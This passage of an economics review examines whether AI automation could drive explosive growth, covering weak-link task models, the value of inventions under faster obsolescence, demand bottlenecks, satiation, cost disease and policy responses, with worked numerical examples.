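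They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, because improving machines at the tasks they already did would have added less and less to productivity.

This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the tasks and judge when machines took them over, a step they call heroic. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the 3.6-point advantage of machines falls to 0.1 points. The lost growth also varies from 57% with σ at 0.1 to 134% with σ at 0.5, and the latter would mean that productivity had fallen since 1950.

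They calculate that making software, which is about 2% of the American economy, infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. Cognitive work that people can do on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of the economy. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% with σ at 0.3 and by 50% with σ at 0.5, and would multiply it by 3.4 with σ at 0.75.

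These figures assume that the people and machines no longer needed for cognitive work do nothing else. If they were just as useful in the remaining tasks, the 19% would become about 79%. Retraining accountants as electricians takes years, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the short run and the larger one to the long run.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation speeds up research as well as production, and research leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people. The economy meets the condition for explosive growth from the start, but removing the weak links takes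 about 40 years.

They regard the two simulations as extremes, but faster change is possible. In their computer industry, machines improved about 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers, whereas the efficiency of AI software has recently more than doubled each year. How much this matters depends on whether cheaper AI can take over more tasks or only does the same ones at lower cost.

### How fast automation would have to advance

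Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Davidson and colleagues reply that automation can keep these bottlenecks from holding back growth if it advances fast enough. The two positions are compatible. Under the formula, automation advances fast enough to produce a given rate of output growth on its own only if the human-only share of tasks shrinks at about (1 − σ) times that rate.

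When σ is 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks each year. The table compares this rate with past rates and with Tadepalli's estimates.

| Case | Remaining human tasks automated per year |
|---|---|
| US private business since 1950 | About 2% |
| US computer industry since 1987 | About 4% |
| Needed for 30% economic growth, σ = 0.61 | About 10% |
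| Needed for 30% economic growth, σ = 0.3 | About 17% |
| Needed in AI research for a software intelligence explosion | About 28% |
| Tadepalli's estimate for AI research | About 69% |

The 28% applies when σ is 0.61 and research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, as it has recently. If Tadepalli's estimate is roughly right, AI research is already being automated fast enough to overcome its weak links. To do the same, the economy as a whole would have to automate five to ten times faster than it has since 1950. Explosive growth therefore depends on whether automation becomes as fast as it is in software for work such as rewiring a house or looking after a confused patient at night, two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades.

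If some tasks always need people, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. But growth could be explosive for some time before that. If machines already do 81% of tasks and could eventually do 95%, the limit on output would rise about sevenfold with σ at 0.3, enough for roughly 7 years of growth at 30% a year. With σ at 0.61, it would rise about thirtyfold, enough for roughly 13 years at that rate.

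The gains may also arrive unevenly. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), firms can save on coordination by letting AI carry out several consecutive steps without a person in between. If AI can do steps one, two, four and five of a job but not step three, a person has to take over in the middle and hand the work back. Once AI can do step three, both handovers disappear, so a small improvement in AI produces a large gain. EconoTimes reports a related argument by Alex Imas and co-authors, who distinguish competence at individual tasks from the ability of AI agents to coordinate within a firm. Better performance on tasks may change wages and prices gradually, whereas crossing a critical threshold in coordination could change employment, wages and market concentration abruptly. If coordination is the weak link, measuring AI on single tasks will give little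 warning of these abrupt changes.

Market demand may help remove weak links, much as the cotton shortage prompted British inventors to adapt their machinery. If a shortage of electricians became the main obstacle to growth, their wages would rise, and so would the potential sales of a robot that could do their work. Higher prices do less to shorten steps whose length depends on biology. A company can pay to enroll more patients in a drug trial, but a one-year trial cannot show whether the drug is safe to take for five years.

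## Models in which expected sales pay for research

A robot electrician will reach the market only if somebody pays to develop it, and most of the growth models discussed so far don't explain why anyone would. In another family of growth models, firms do research until its cost equals the expected value of the monopoly that a successful invention brings, so demand pull is built into the mathematics.

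### The value of an invention

Paul Romer's "Endogenous Technological Change" (1990) explained why inventors need a monopoly. A design costs the same to develop whether the inventor sells a thousand units or a million. If rivals could copy the design at once, competition would push the price down to the cost of producing each unit, and the inventor could not recover the cost of the research. A patent lets the inventor charge more than the cost of production.

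In Romer's model, the monopoly lasts for ever because new products never displace old ones. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt dropped that assumption in "A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction" (1992). In their model, each invention makes the previous one obsolete, so an inventor earns profits only until somebody finds the next improvement. A simple formula covers both cases:

V = π / (i + δ − g)

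Here V is the value of the invention, π is the yearly profit, i is the interest rate, g is the yearly growth of the market, and δ is the rate of obsolescence, meaning the rate at which rivals' inventions end such monopolies. In Romer's model, δ is zero. The formula applies only when i + δ is larger than g.

Suppose an invention earns $10 million a year, the interest rate and the rate of obsolescence are both 5%, and the market isn't growing. The invention is worth $10 million divided by 0.10, or $100 million. If research speeds up and obsolescence rises to 45%, the value drops to $20 million, because the inventor now expects to stay ahead for about two years instead of twenty. If the market also grows by 20% a year, the value recovers to about $33 million.

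That recovery is more likely for a single market that grows faster than the rest of the economy. When the whole economy speeds up, interest rates tend to rise too, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. If 20% growth pushed the interest rate from 5% to 25%, the two changes would cancel out, and the invention would again be worth $20 million. Later inventors would still start with larger markets.

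### When research becomes cheaper

Faster obsolescence lowers the reward for an invention, but AI also lowers the cost of making one. Firms keep starting projects until the value equals the research cost, C. Setting V equal to C gives the rate of obsolescence at which they break even:

δ = π/C − i + g

In Aghion and Howitt's model, this is also the rate of innovation, since each invention replaces the one before. The table uses the same $10 million profit and 5% interest rate, with no market growth. The last column assumes that each new product is 10% better than the one it replaces.

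| Research cost per invention | New products per year | Average lead | Research spending per year | Growth in quality per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.05 | 20 years | $5 million | 0.5% |
| $20 million | 0.45 | 2.2 years | $9 million | 4.4% |
| $2 million | 4.95 | 2.4 months | $9.9 million | 60% |

When the cost falls from $20 million to $2 million, innovation becomes 11 times as fast, even though each inventor stays ahead for only 2.4 months. Short leads therefore do not stop innovation as long as costs fall with them. But total research spending never exceeds the market's annual profit of $10 million. In this model, expected sales determine research spending, while the amount of innovation it produces depends on technology.

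The last row is possible only if the whole cost of an invention can fall. If every new product needs a clinical trial costing $16 million, like the vaccines in Finkelstein's study, then each product will still cost at least $16 million even if AI researchers are free. With the same profit, firms would introduce at most about 0.58 products a year, and quality would grow by less than 6%. Weak links therefore slow research and also set a minimum cost that sales must cover.

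The table also assumes that profit stays at $10 million. If faster research means smaller improvements, inventors will have to charge less, because customers can stay with the old product.

AI companies already face something like the situation in the last row. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, told Epoch AI in 2025 that companies keep paying to develop better language models, although a rival soon releases a better one and customers quickly switch. He wondered how long this could last, and explained that in growth models like Aghion and Howitt's, inventions must arrive far enough apart for any of them to be profitable. Simple versions of these growth models also treat research as a matter of spending on equipment, so automating the researchers changes nothing. Trammell considered that too extreme, and if he had to choose, he would prefer Jones's model, in which a shortage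 of researchers holds back growth.

### Business stealing

A new product can be very profitable without adding much to the economy. Trammell's example is a company like Amazon, which may spend billions on logistics to win customers who would otherwise shop at Walmart and be only slightly worse off. Economists call this business stealing. Aghion and Howitt showed in 1992 that business stealing can lead firms to do too much research, because a firm counts the profits it takes from a rival as a gain.

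Trammell also described a paper by James Bessen and a co-author which argues that, over the past century, new research has increasingly displaced earlier research. He wasn't sure this was entirely right. If it is, some of what economists measure as diminishing returns to research is really rivalry. Growth models that use a beta of about 3 for the whole economy would then be too pessimistic about how hard ideas are to find, but AI researchers might spend much of their time helping companies take each other's customers.

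In the appendix to the paper that introduced the weak-link model of AI, Aghion and colleagues conclude that AI could slow or even end growth if some steps of innovation still need people. This could happen because increased business stealing would discourage investment in those steps.

Suppose that AI does its part of each research project for free and that the human part costs $30 million. A new product is worth its annual profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the obsolescence rate, so with a profit of $10 million and an interest rate of 5%, firms break even at an obsolescence rate of about 28%. If every new product needs the human part, research slows until obsolescence falls to 28% and then continues at that pace. But if AI can copy or slightly improve existing products without human help, it might push obsolescence to 45% on its own. A new product would then be worth only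 $20 million, and no firm would pay $30 million for the human part.

Growth therefore ends only if AI is good at taking over existing markets but cannot open up new ones alone. Patents could also keep growth from ending if courts enforced them against close imitations. The argument is much weaker for AI research, where AI systems might eventually do every step, than for drugs, where people still have to run trials and volunteer for them.

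### How much of the value inventors keep

Even an inventor with a secure monopoly shares the benefits with customers, who would often have paid more than the price. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. The share that innovators keep is called appropriability, and faster research can reduce it.

Suppose that an invention is worth $100 million a year to society and that its inventor earns $10 million of that. Later inventions build on it, so the benefits continue after the inventor has lost the market. At an interest rate of 5%, the benefits are worth $2 billion in total. The inventor receives 5% of this total if the annual rate of obsolescence is 5%, and 1% if the rate is 45%.

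In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI won't change the economy mainly through research. They note that firms capture little of the value of their research, so AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary work. They also think that research contributes less to growth than people assume. According to official estimates, privately financed research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, when output per worker-hour grew by about 1.9% a year. Including public research raises the contribution to about 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the total. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings, better management and learning on the job.

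Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that these figures may understate the contribution of research, because its benefits spread widely and are hard to trace. For example, a new machine counts as investment when a factory buys it, even though someone had to invent it first.

The argument also concerns where companies will use AI, a separate question from how fast the economy can grow. Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to accelerate growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. Inventors have captured little of the value of their inventions for decades, and the economy has grown anyway. Low appropriability would reduce growth from its present rate only if inventors' share fell further and research costs did not fall enough to compensate.

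AI companies' research on their own software is a partial exception. A company that finds a more efficient algorithm can use it immediately to cut its own costs, without selling it. It still loses the advantage when rivals discover the same algorithm.

### Who can afford new products

The profit in the formula depends on how money is distributed as well as on how much there is. In Reto Foellmi and Josef Zweimüller's model, from "Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations" (2006), people buy goods in order of priority, starting with necessities, so richer households buy new products first. Inequality then has two opposite effects on research. Inventors can charge more for a new product because rich customers will pay more, but fewer people can afford it and it takes longer to become a mass-market product.

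In a town of 1,000 households with equal incomes, an inventor can earn $10,000 from a new product if each household will pay $10 for it. If the same total income is distributed unequally, perhaps only 100 households will buy the product. If they pay $150 each, the inventor earns $15,000, so inequality makes the invention more valuable. But if a traditional product is nearly as good and those 100 households will pay no more than $50 each for the new one, sales are only $5,000.

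In the 2006 model, the effect on prices is stronger, so more inequality leads to more innovation. In a 2017 version, Foellmi and Zweimüller found that this result depends on how much better the new products are. When innovators have only a small advantage over traditional producers, they can't raise prices much, and moving income from rich to poor speeds up growth.

If automation moves income from workers to the owners of AI systems, the effect on the reward for inventing depends partly on how the owners use that income. Spending it on new medicines or private space travel could maintain the reward. But the owners might reinvest most of the money, and one recent model shows how that could hold back research.

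### The demand bottleneck

*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, is the most direct attempt to include demand in a model of transformative AI. Rungcharoenkitkul argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment, and that the resulting smaller consumer market might not reward AI innovation enough for it to continue.

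BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes a model in which AI capital can take over a rising share of tasks. Workers and capital owners spend different shares of any extra income. Firms pay for the next innovation only if they expect future profits to cover the cost, as in Aghion and Howitt's model.

The bottleneck develops as firms automate tasks and income moves from workers, who spend it on goods and services, to further investment in AI. The economy can produce more, but its consumer base may shrink. Firms anticipate this, and at some point they no longer expect to profit from automating the next task. Productivity then stalls even though the technology could still advance.

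Individual firms have little reason to prevent this. When a company replaces its workers, it saves all of their wages but loses only the small part of their spending that went to its own products. BIS cites Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), who show that a similar effect can lead firms to automate more than they would if they could coordinate.

The BIS set the model's profit margins, product turnover and duration of innovators' profits to standard values. It then created four scenarios by varying how many tasks AI can do and how strongly innovation depends on consumer demand. The natural rate of interest in the last column is roughly the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

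| Scenario | Growth of output | Labour share | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Higher than under a demand bottleneck | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Rises permanently by a fixed amount | Higher than under a demand bottleneck | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Falls, but less than under transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its earlier level |

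The labour share falls less under a demand bottleneck than under transformative AI because automation stops before it has replaced everyone. Workers who keep their jobs also keep spending, so this scenario produces disappointing growth rather than a collapse. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas likewise expects weak demand to reduce AI-driven growth rather than turn it negative. BIS plots growth to 2060 on a scale that ends at 5% a year, so even in its transformative scenario growth apparently stays far below 30% for most of that period.

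BIS does not say how likely each scenario is. The bottleneck follows from the assumption that innovation relies heavily on consumer demand, and BIS is uncertain how strong that reliance is. It is equally uncertain how quickly competition will reduce AI companies' profit margins and how soon their products and equipment will become obsolete. In the formula, the reliance on demand and the fall in margins affect π, and obsolescence affects δ.

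It also matters whether the consumer market shrinks in absolute terms or only as a share of output. Suppose output is 100, of which people consume 75. If output doubles over 20 years while investment rises from 25% to 60% of it, consumption grows only slightly, to 80, and falls from 75% to 40% of output.

For an inventor, this lowers market growth, g, from about 3.5% a year to 0.3%. With an interest rate of 5%, obsolescence of 5% and an initial profit of $10 million, the value of an invention falls by a third, from about $153 million to $103 million. But if obsolescence is 45%, the value falls by only about 6%, because an inventor who expects to lose the market in two years gains little from its growth after that. Expectations of a weak consumer market therefore discourage long-lived inventions, such as drugs with strong patents, much more than short-lived ones, such as the next version of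 a language model.

The investment share cannot rise forever, and once it settles at 60%, consumption again grows as fast as output and g recovers. For the slowdown to last, research has to remain expensive relative to consumer sales, which could happen if the cost of an innovation rises in line with output while profits rise in line with consumption. In the example, consumption falls from 75% to 40% of output, so profits would fall by nearly half relative to costs. An innovation that costs $20 million and used to earn $10 million a year would earn the equivalent of $5.3 million, and firms would introduce about 0.22 new products a year instead of 0.45.

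Automated research counteracts this decline by making innovation cheaper. If AI halved the cost of an innovation over the same period, it would offset the whole decline. Demand would therefore remain a bottleneck only if consumer sales fell relative to output faster than AI reduced research costs. That seems unlikely for software, but it could happen for physical products, whose development costs include laboratories and trials that AI does not make much cheaper.

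### Other buyers

Firms, as well as consumers, buy inventions. In the example, investment rises from 25 to 120, so the market for better chips, factory robots and business software becomes almost five times as large. Schmookler and Scherer found that patents for capital goods followed investment, which suggests that inventors would respond by working on machines for firms instead of products for households. Leaving aside governments and foreign trade, output consists of consumption and investment, so total sales need not fall.

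Someone who believes in the demand bottleneck can answer that firms buy machines to make goods they can sell. A company won't buy robots to make more shoes if it expects to sell fewer. But machines can also make other machines, and chips can run the AI systems that design better chips. These investments can pay as long as their owners expect somebody to want the eventual output, even decades later. BIS's model allows for this by varying how much innovation relies on consumer demand, and the bottleneck disappears where that reliance is weak.

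Governments can also pay for research that no company expects to profit from. Erdil and Barnett report that public money accounts for about a quarter of American research spending. They cite an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) that this spending is responsible for about a quarter of growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). That is about 0.2 percentage points a year, the same as the official estimate for private research, which receives about three times as much money. The two estimates come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that research can be sustained by more than private profit.

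If AI cut the cost of a research project by 90%, a government could fund ten times as many projects with the same budget. But many governments rely heavily on wage taxes, so they would need to tax capital or consumption more if labour's share of income fell. Companies would also have to turn the discoveries into products, so expected sales would still matter unless the government paid for development too or promised to buy the result.

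### Investment races

Rivalry can also raise spending. Suppose that several companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and that each wins a share equal to its share of their total spending. Two companies will spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion in total, because beyond that point an extra dollar brings in less than a dollar of revenue. Five companies will spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion in total. The market is worth the same in both cases, so the additional $30 billion comes from the larger number of competitors.

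*The AI investment race* (2026), another BIS paper, applies a more detailed version of this reasoning to AI companies competing for a few dominant positions. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, it estimates that these companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, rising to about three times where demand is less elastic. The ratio is presumably higher there because extra capacity mostly lowers prices and adds little to total revenue, but each company still wants a larger share.

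These estimates compare investment with what would be best for society rather than with sales. In the simple example, even five companies together spend less than the $100 billion they expect to earn. Competition alone can use up most of the profit, but investment exceeds what sales justify only if companies also expect too much. In a simulation reported by BIS, the sector as a whole can lose money when AI is half as productive as expected.

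BIS compares the present AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. Each began with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more capital than the returns justified, and ended in a recession. An AI bust could be severe because AI companies have borrowed heavily, own shares in each other, and would have to sell specialised hardware cheaply.

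A race can therefore fund research ahead of sales, but probably not for decades. How much this limit matters depends on the kind of growth. Chan and colleagues calculated that AI progress could become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation of AI research, so a boom lasting a few years might be long enough for that acceleration. Existing chips would stay in use after a bust, possibly at lower prices, and a software intelligence explosion needs no new chips. A collapse in investment would do much more damage to the slower feedback loops, in which a richer economy builds more chip factories and power stations.

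High spending might also be a reasonable bet on very large profits. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate the growth that the investment would imply if investors expected such profits. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030, and expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, with substantial risk. Even on this reading, the investment implies growth far below 30% a year.

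## Models in which the extra output lacks buyers

In the BIS model, weak consumer demand stops firms from paying for the next innovation. A simpler worry is that the innovations arrive and the machines are ready to run, but too few people buy what the machines can make. People may have the money but spend it on things that AI doesn't make cheaper, or they may want the goods but have lost the wages that used to pay for them. A public payment to households would replace lost wages, but it would not make people want more of the goods they already have enough of.

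### Artificial light

Light is a well-documented case of a product that became almost free. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimate that its inflation-adjusted price in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, as gas, kerosene and electricity replaced candles made of animal fat. Total use rose 40,000-fold. *Seven centuries of energy services* puts the rise in total use lower, at 25,000-fold. It reports that use per person rose 6,500-fold while income per person rose 15-fold.

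These figures imply that spending on light per person only about doubled, since 6,500 divided by 3,000 is 2.2. Light's share of income therefore fell to about a seventh of its level in 1800, or to a little under a quarter with the higher estimate of total use.

The share probably didn't fall steadily. The price elasticity of demand for light reached −1.7 in the late nineteenth century. At that value, a 10% price cut raises use by about 20%, so total spending on light rises by 8%. Kerosene lamps and coin-operated gas meters had made better lighting available to poorer households, whose use of light had lagged far behind that of richer ones. In the twentieth century, the elasticity fell rapidly. At −0.5, for example, the same price cut raises use by only 5%, and spending falls by 5%. A product can therefore take a growing share of spending for decades before its share starts to shrink.

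Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories disputes that the share shrank at all. In the article *LEDs*, he said that the world had spent about 0.72% of its income on light for three centuries, in rich and poor countries alike. If so, people respond to cheaper light by buying proportionally more of it. Fouquet and Pearson think this response is unlikely to stay the same at every stage of development. Their data follow Britain through time, whereas Tsao and a co-author fitted a single line to data from six continents and three centuries, which could hide a rise and a later fall. Fouquet and Pearson's estimates are more convincing for Britain, but the disagreement shows how hard it is to establish that demand for even a simple product has weakened.

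Imas uses light as an example of satiation, arguing that its use rose less than its price fell. In the British data, use rose more than the price fell, although people also became much richer. Light is therefore good evidence that a cheap product can shrink as a share of spending, but weaker evidence that people eventually want no more of it.

Fouquet (2017) provides some evidence that the benefits level off. He estimated the consumer surplus (the value people received beyond what they paid) from heating, transport and lighting. As a share of national income, this surplus rose from the early nineteenth century until the second half of the twentieth, then began to decline. But because income was growing, the benefits themselves may still have been rising.

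### Cost disease and measured growth

A care worker can't look after many more people per hour than in 1960, but care homes have to compete on wages with industries where productivity has risen. Care therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying it, it takes a growing share of their spending, a pattern economists call cost disease. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that if farm productivity doubled again tomorrow, the effect would barely show in the national statistics, because farming is already a small part of the economy.

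Growth in inflation-adjusted output is roughly an average of the growth rates of everything people buy, weighted by each item's share of spending. A product whose output doubles in a year adds ten percentage points to growth if it accounts for 10% of spending, but only a tenth of a point if it accounts for 0.1%.

Suppose people spend half their money on AI-made goods and half on everything else. Productivity rises 30% a year for AI-made goods and 1% a year for the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. The relative price of AI-made goods then falls tenfold about every nine years.

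| Year | Relative price of AI-made goods | Their share of spending | Growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 15.5% |
| 9 | 1/10 | 24% | 8.0% |
| 18 | 1/100 | 9% | 3.6% |
| 27 | 1/1,000 | 3% | 1.9% |

Growth falls below 2% even though AI keeps improving as fast as before and people buy 32 times as many AI-made goods, relative to other things, as they did at the start. Apart from the 1% annual growth, output per worker can rise at most fourfold, which is also the limit in the weak-link formula when AI does half of all tasks.

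The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity were one, AI-made goods would keep half of all spending and growth would stay at 15.5%. If it were above one, their share would rise and growth would accelerate, at least until people had no other spending left to cut. British demand for light in the late nineteenth century is an example of this second case.

People can gain a lot even when measured growth is slow. Coey (2025) considers an economy in which AI produces rapidly growing amounts of computer code. The price of code falls faster than output rises, so code's contribution to measured growth approaches zero. People could still benefit as much as they would from an enormous rise in their original income.

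Official statistics can also miss improvements altogether. In the 1990s, Nordhaus's *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* compared the price of light itself with the price that a traditional index would show. It found that such indexes had understated growth in the output of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century, or about 3.5 percentage points a year. If light accounts for 0.72% of spending, correcting this error adds only about 0.025 points to annual growth in the whole economy. Better measurement of a few very cheap products would therefore not reveal explosive growth. The correction would be large only if there were similar errors across much of the economy.

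Cost disease could limit growth permanently, but the limit depends on technology as well as demand. Buyers' preferences determine how much the slow industries count in overall growth, and those industries are slow because their technology improves slowly. If automated research eventually sped them up too, the limit would rise or disappear.

### New kinds of goods

Satiation with AI-made goods would not by itself stop total spending from growing. Someone who has all the software and furniture they want can still pay for restaurant meals or a private tutor, so spending could shift toward labor-intensive services, as in cost disease. Total demand would stop growing only if people wanted no more of anything that money can buy.

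Imas doubts this will happen, because people keep finding new things to want. Earlier generations did not imagine air conditioning, cosmetic surgery or video games, and AI might add artificial companions or treatments that extend life. This is a strong reply to the idea that consumption has a fixed limit, but some new wants would raise growth more than others. AI could make video games at very low cost, but cosmetic surgery needs surgeons and operating theatres, so a shift towards it would raise growth only if AI could also do that work.

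The historical evidence also comes from much slower growth. British income per person took 200 years to rise 15-fold. At 30% a year, output would rise that much in about ten years. People may well want 15 times as much eventually, but they would have to discover the new goods, learn to use them and find time for them within a decade. If they couldn't, spending would lag behind what the economy could produce, even if their demand was never permanently satiated.

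### When income moves from workers to owners

In the other kind of model, many people want the goods but can't afford them. Imas begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The owners together buy 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

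Imas's formal model works in the same way. Firms produce only what people will buy and leave the remaining machines idle. Part of consumption, called baseline consumption, does not depend on current income. The rest depends on how much of each extra dollar people spend. Since every purchase becomes somebody's income, and that person spends part of it again, total output is:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − share of extra income spent)

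In Imas's example, workers spend 90% of extra income, owners spend 20%, and advanced AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 5% and lowers prices by 30%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Share of extra income spent | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100 | 40 ÷ 0.765 = about 52 |

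Output falls by almost half while the economy's ability to produce increases. One reason is near-satiation, which keeps baseline consumption from rising by more than 5% despite much lower prices. If baseline consumption doubled to about 76, output would stay at 100. If it rose above 80, output would increase even if workers received no income.

The most important assumption is that nobody invests what the owners save. Normally, if an owner saves $80 of an extra $100, a company can borrow that $80 to help build a factory, and its payments to builders and suppliers replace the missing consumer spending. Imas calls the assumption strong and says it is meant to isolate the effect of moving income from workers to owners.

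When Imas adds investment, output falls further, to about 37. Firms that expect poor sales have little reason to expand, so investment shrinks along with consumption. To keep output at 100, the economy would have to invest more than half of what it produced, compared with 15% before AI. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects.

But models of automated research describe an economy with many such projects, from chip factories to power stations. Imas's example is more relevant to a world where AI replaces workers without creating many new opportunities to invest.

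Imas concludes that AI will probably not make the economy shrink. Workers are likely to keep their advantage for some time in jobs that need physical presence or personal trust, so the labour share should fall more gradually. Governments would also probably respond before output collapsed. Imas still finds that weak demand makes explosive growth less likely.

In the example, moving income to owners lowers output only while the labour share is falling. Because that share can't fall below zero, this assumption alone reduces the level of output without slowing growth permanently. The other assumption, satiation, has a more lasting effect. If baseline consumption stays at 40 however cheap goods become, better technology never raises output above 52.

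### Lower interest rates

When people want to save more than firms want to invest, a central bank can lower interest rates. Borrowing then costs firms less, and households have less reason to save. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) examines whether lower rates would be enough to prevent a slump caused by AI. In its model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital also value wealth for its own sake and save a growing share of their income as they become richer.

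They simulate a much smaller change than Imas does. AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and increases potential output, the amount the economy could produce with full employment, by 10%. If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate fixed, actual output falls by about 7%, because total income from capital does not change in their equations when that rate is fixed. Suppose output starts at 100 and capital income at 40. Capital income stays at 40 but is now 43% of output, so output must have fallen to about 93, and workers' income falls from 60 to 53.

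If the central bank instead adjusts interest rates to maintain full employment, output rises by 10%, from 100 to 110. At first, firms invest heavily in new equipment and workers' consumption drops. In the long run, workers receive 57% of output, or about 63, more than they had at the start. The same technology can therefore produce a slump or a boom, depending on policy.

In the early years, automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so real wages fall mainly through higher prices. The central bank may then have to choose between more inflation and more unemployment, even though productivity is rising.

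When the investment boom ends, weak consumption may require interest rates below zero. Central banks can't lower rates much below zero, because people would rather hold cash. In a version of the simulation where safe bonds initially return about 0.5%, the economy reaches this limit and remains below its potential. Fornaro and Wolf propose subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would lower firms' costs and give workers more to spend.

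They do not predict a slump, and they acknowledge that AI might raise demand if it sped up long-run growth, because owners who expected rapid growth would invest and consume more. Automated research is supposed to speed up long-run growth, but their simulation covers a single wave of automation. Their results are therefore better evidence that weak demand could interrupt the arrival of AI's benefits than that it would cap growth for decades.

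### The AI layoff trap

Firms may replace workers even when they can see their customers disappearing, because competitors bear most of the lost sales. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) calculate how much excess automation results.

With their illustrative values, a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same work for $30, so the firm saves $70 by automating. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits, and would have spent half of the unrecovered $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has seven equal firms, the one that automates loses only $5 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $30.

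Automating each further task costs more than the last, so the firm continues until the next one would cost $65. If all seven firms could make a binding agreement, they would stop at $35. Acting separately, they automate almost twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and stop at the level that maximises profits, so competition makes the problem worse.

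The trap is most obvious when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI costs $80, replacing a worker saves the firm $20 but costs the industry $35 in sales. The firm bears only $5 of that loss, so it gains $15, while the industry as a whole loses $15. If AI is easy to install, every firm automates everything and all end up with lower profits.

In the model's basic version, AI and people produce the same amount and firms sell all of it, so weak demand lowers prices and profits but not the number of goods sold. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI produce more than people, they find that firms automate even faster, and they acknowledge that lower prices bring consumers real benefits that their welfare measure leaves out. The trap therefore makes firms adopt AI too fast. It could slow growth indirectly if lower profits discouraged them from paying for research.

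The model also covers only one industry, so money spent elsewhere counts as lost. In the $30 example, the problem would disappear if the owners spent at least half their profits on the industry's own products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that studying one industry understates the danger, because layoffs in each industry reduce sales in all the others. That is true, but the owners' purchases from other industries also create sales there, so the outcome for the whole economy again depends on whether owners spend or invest what they gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the problem as a vulnerability rather than a present crisis, and suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs.

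Their preferred remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it imposes on rivals, which is $30 in the example with seven firms. A universal basic income would not reduce automation, because a firm would receive the extra sales whether or not it replaced its workers. But it would increase total spending, so it addresses a shortage of buyers more directly than the tax does.

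### A shrinking capital stock

Imas also discusses "Robots Are Us", a 2015 model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation shrinks the economy because people save too little, whereas the problem in Imas's account is that owners save too much.

In the model, people live for two periods. They work and save in the first, then live on their savings in the second. Some workers develop software and others provide personal services. When software starts to last longer, developers are at first in high demand and the economy grows. But as old software accumulates, companies need fewer people to write new programs. Developers move into personal services, which lowers wages there as well. Young people then have less to save, and since their savings pay for the next generation's machines and buildings, the capital stock shrinks.

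In one simulation that Imas reports, young people save 20% of their income. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. Wages drop by 25% and the capital stock by 65%. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so this is a lasting decline rather than a recession, but governments would have decades to respond. With a saving rate of 85%, people become permanently better off instead.

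In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) likewise find that more productive robots are more likely to harm later generations when saving is low. In some versions, small improvements in robots make people worse off while large ones make them better off in the long run. Transfers between generations can ensure that everyone gains.

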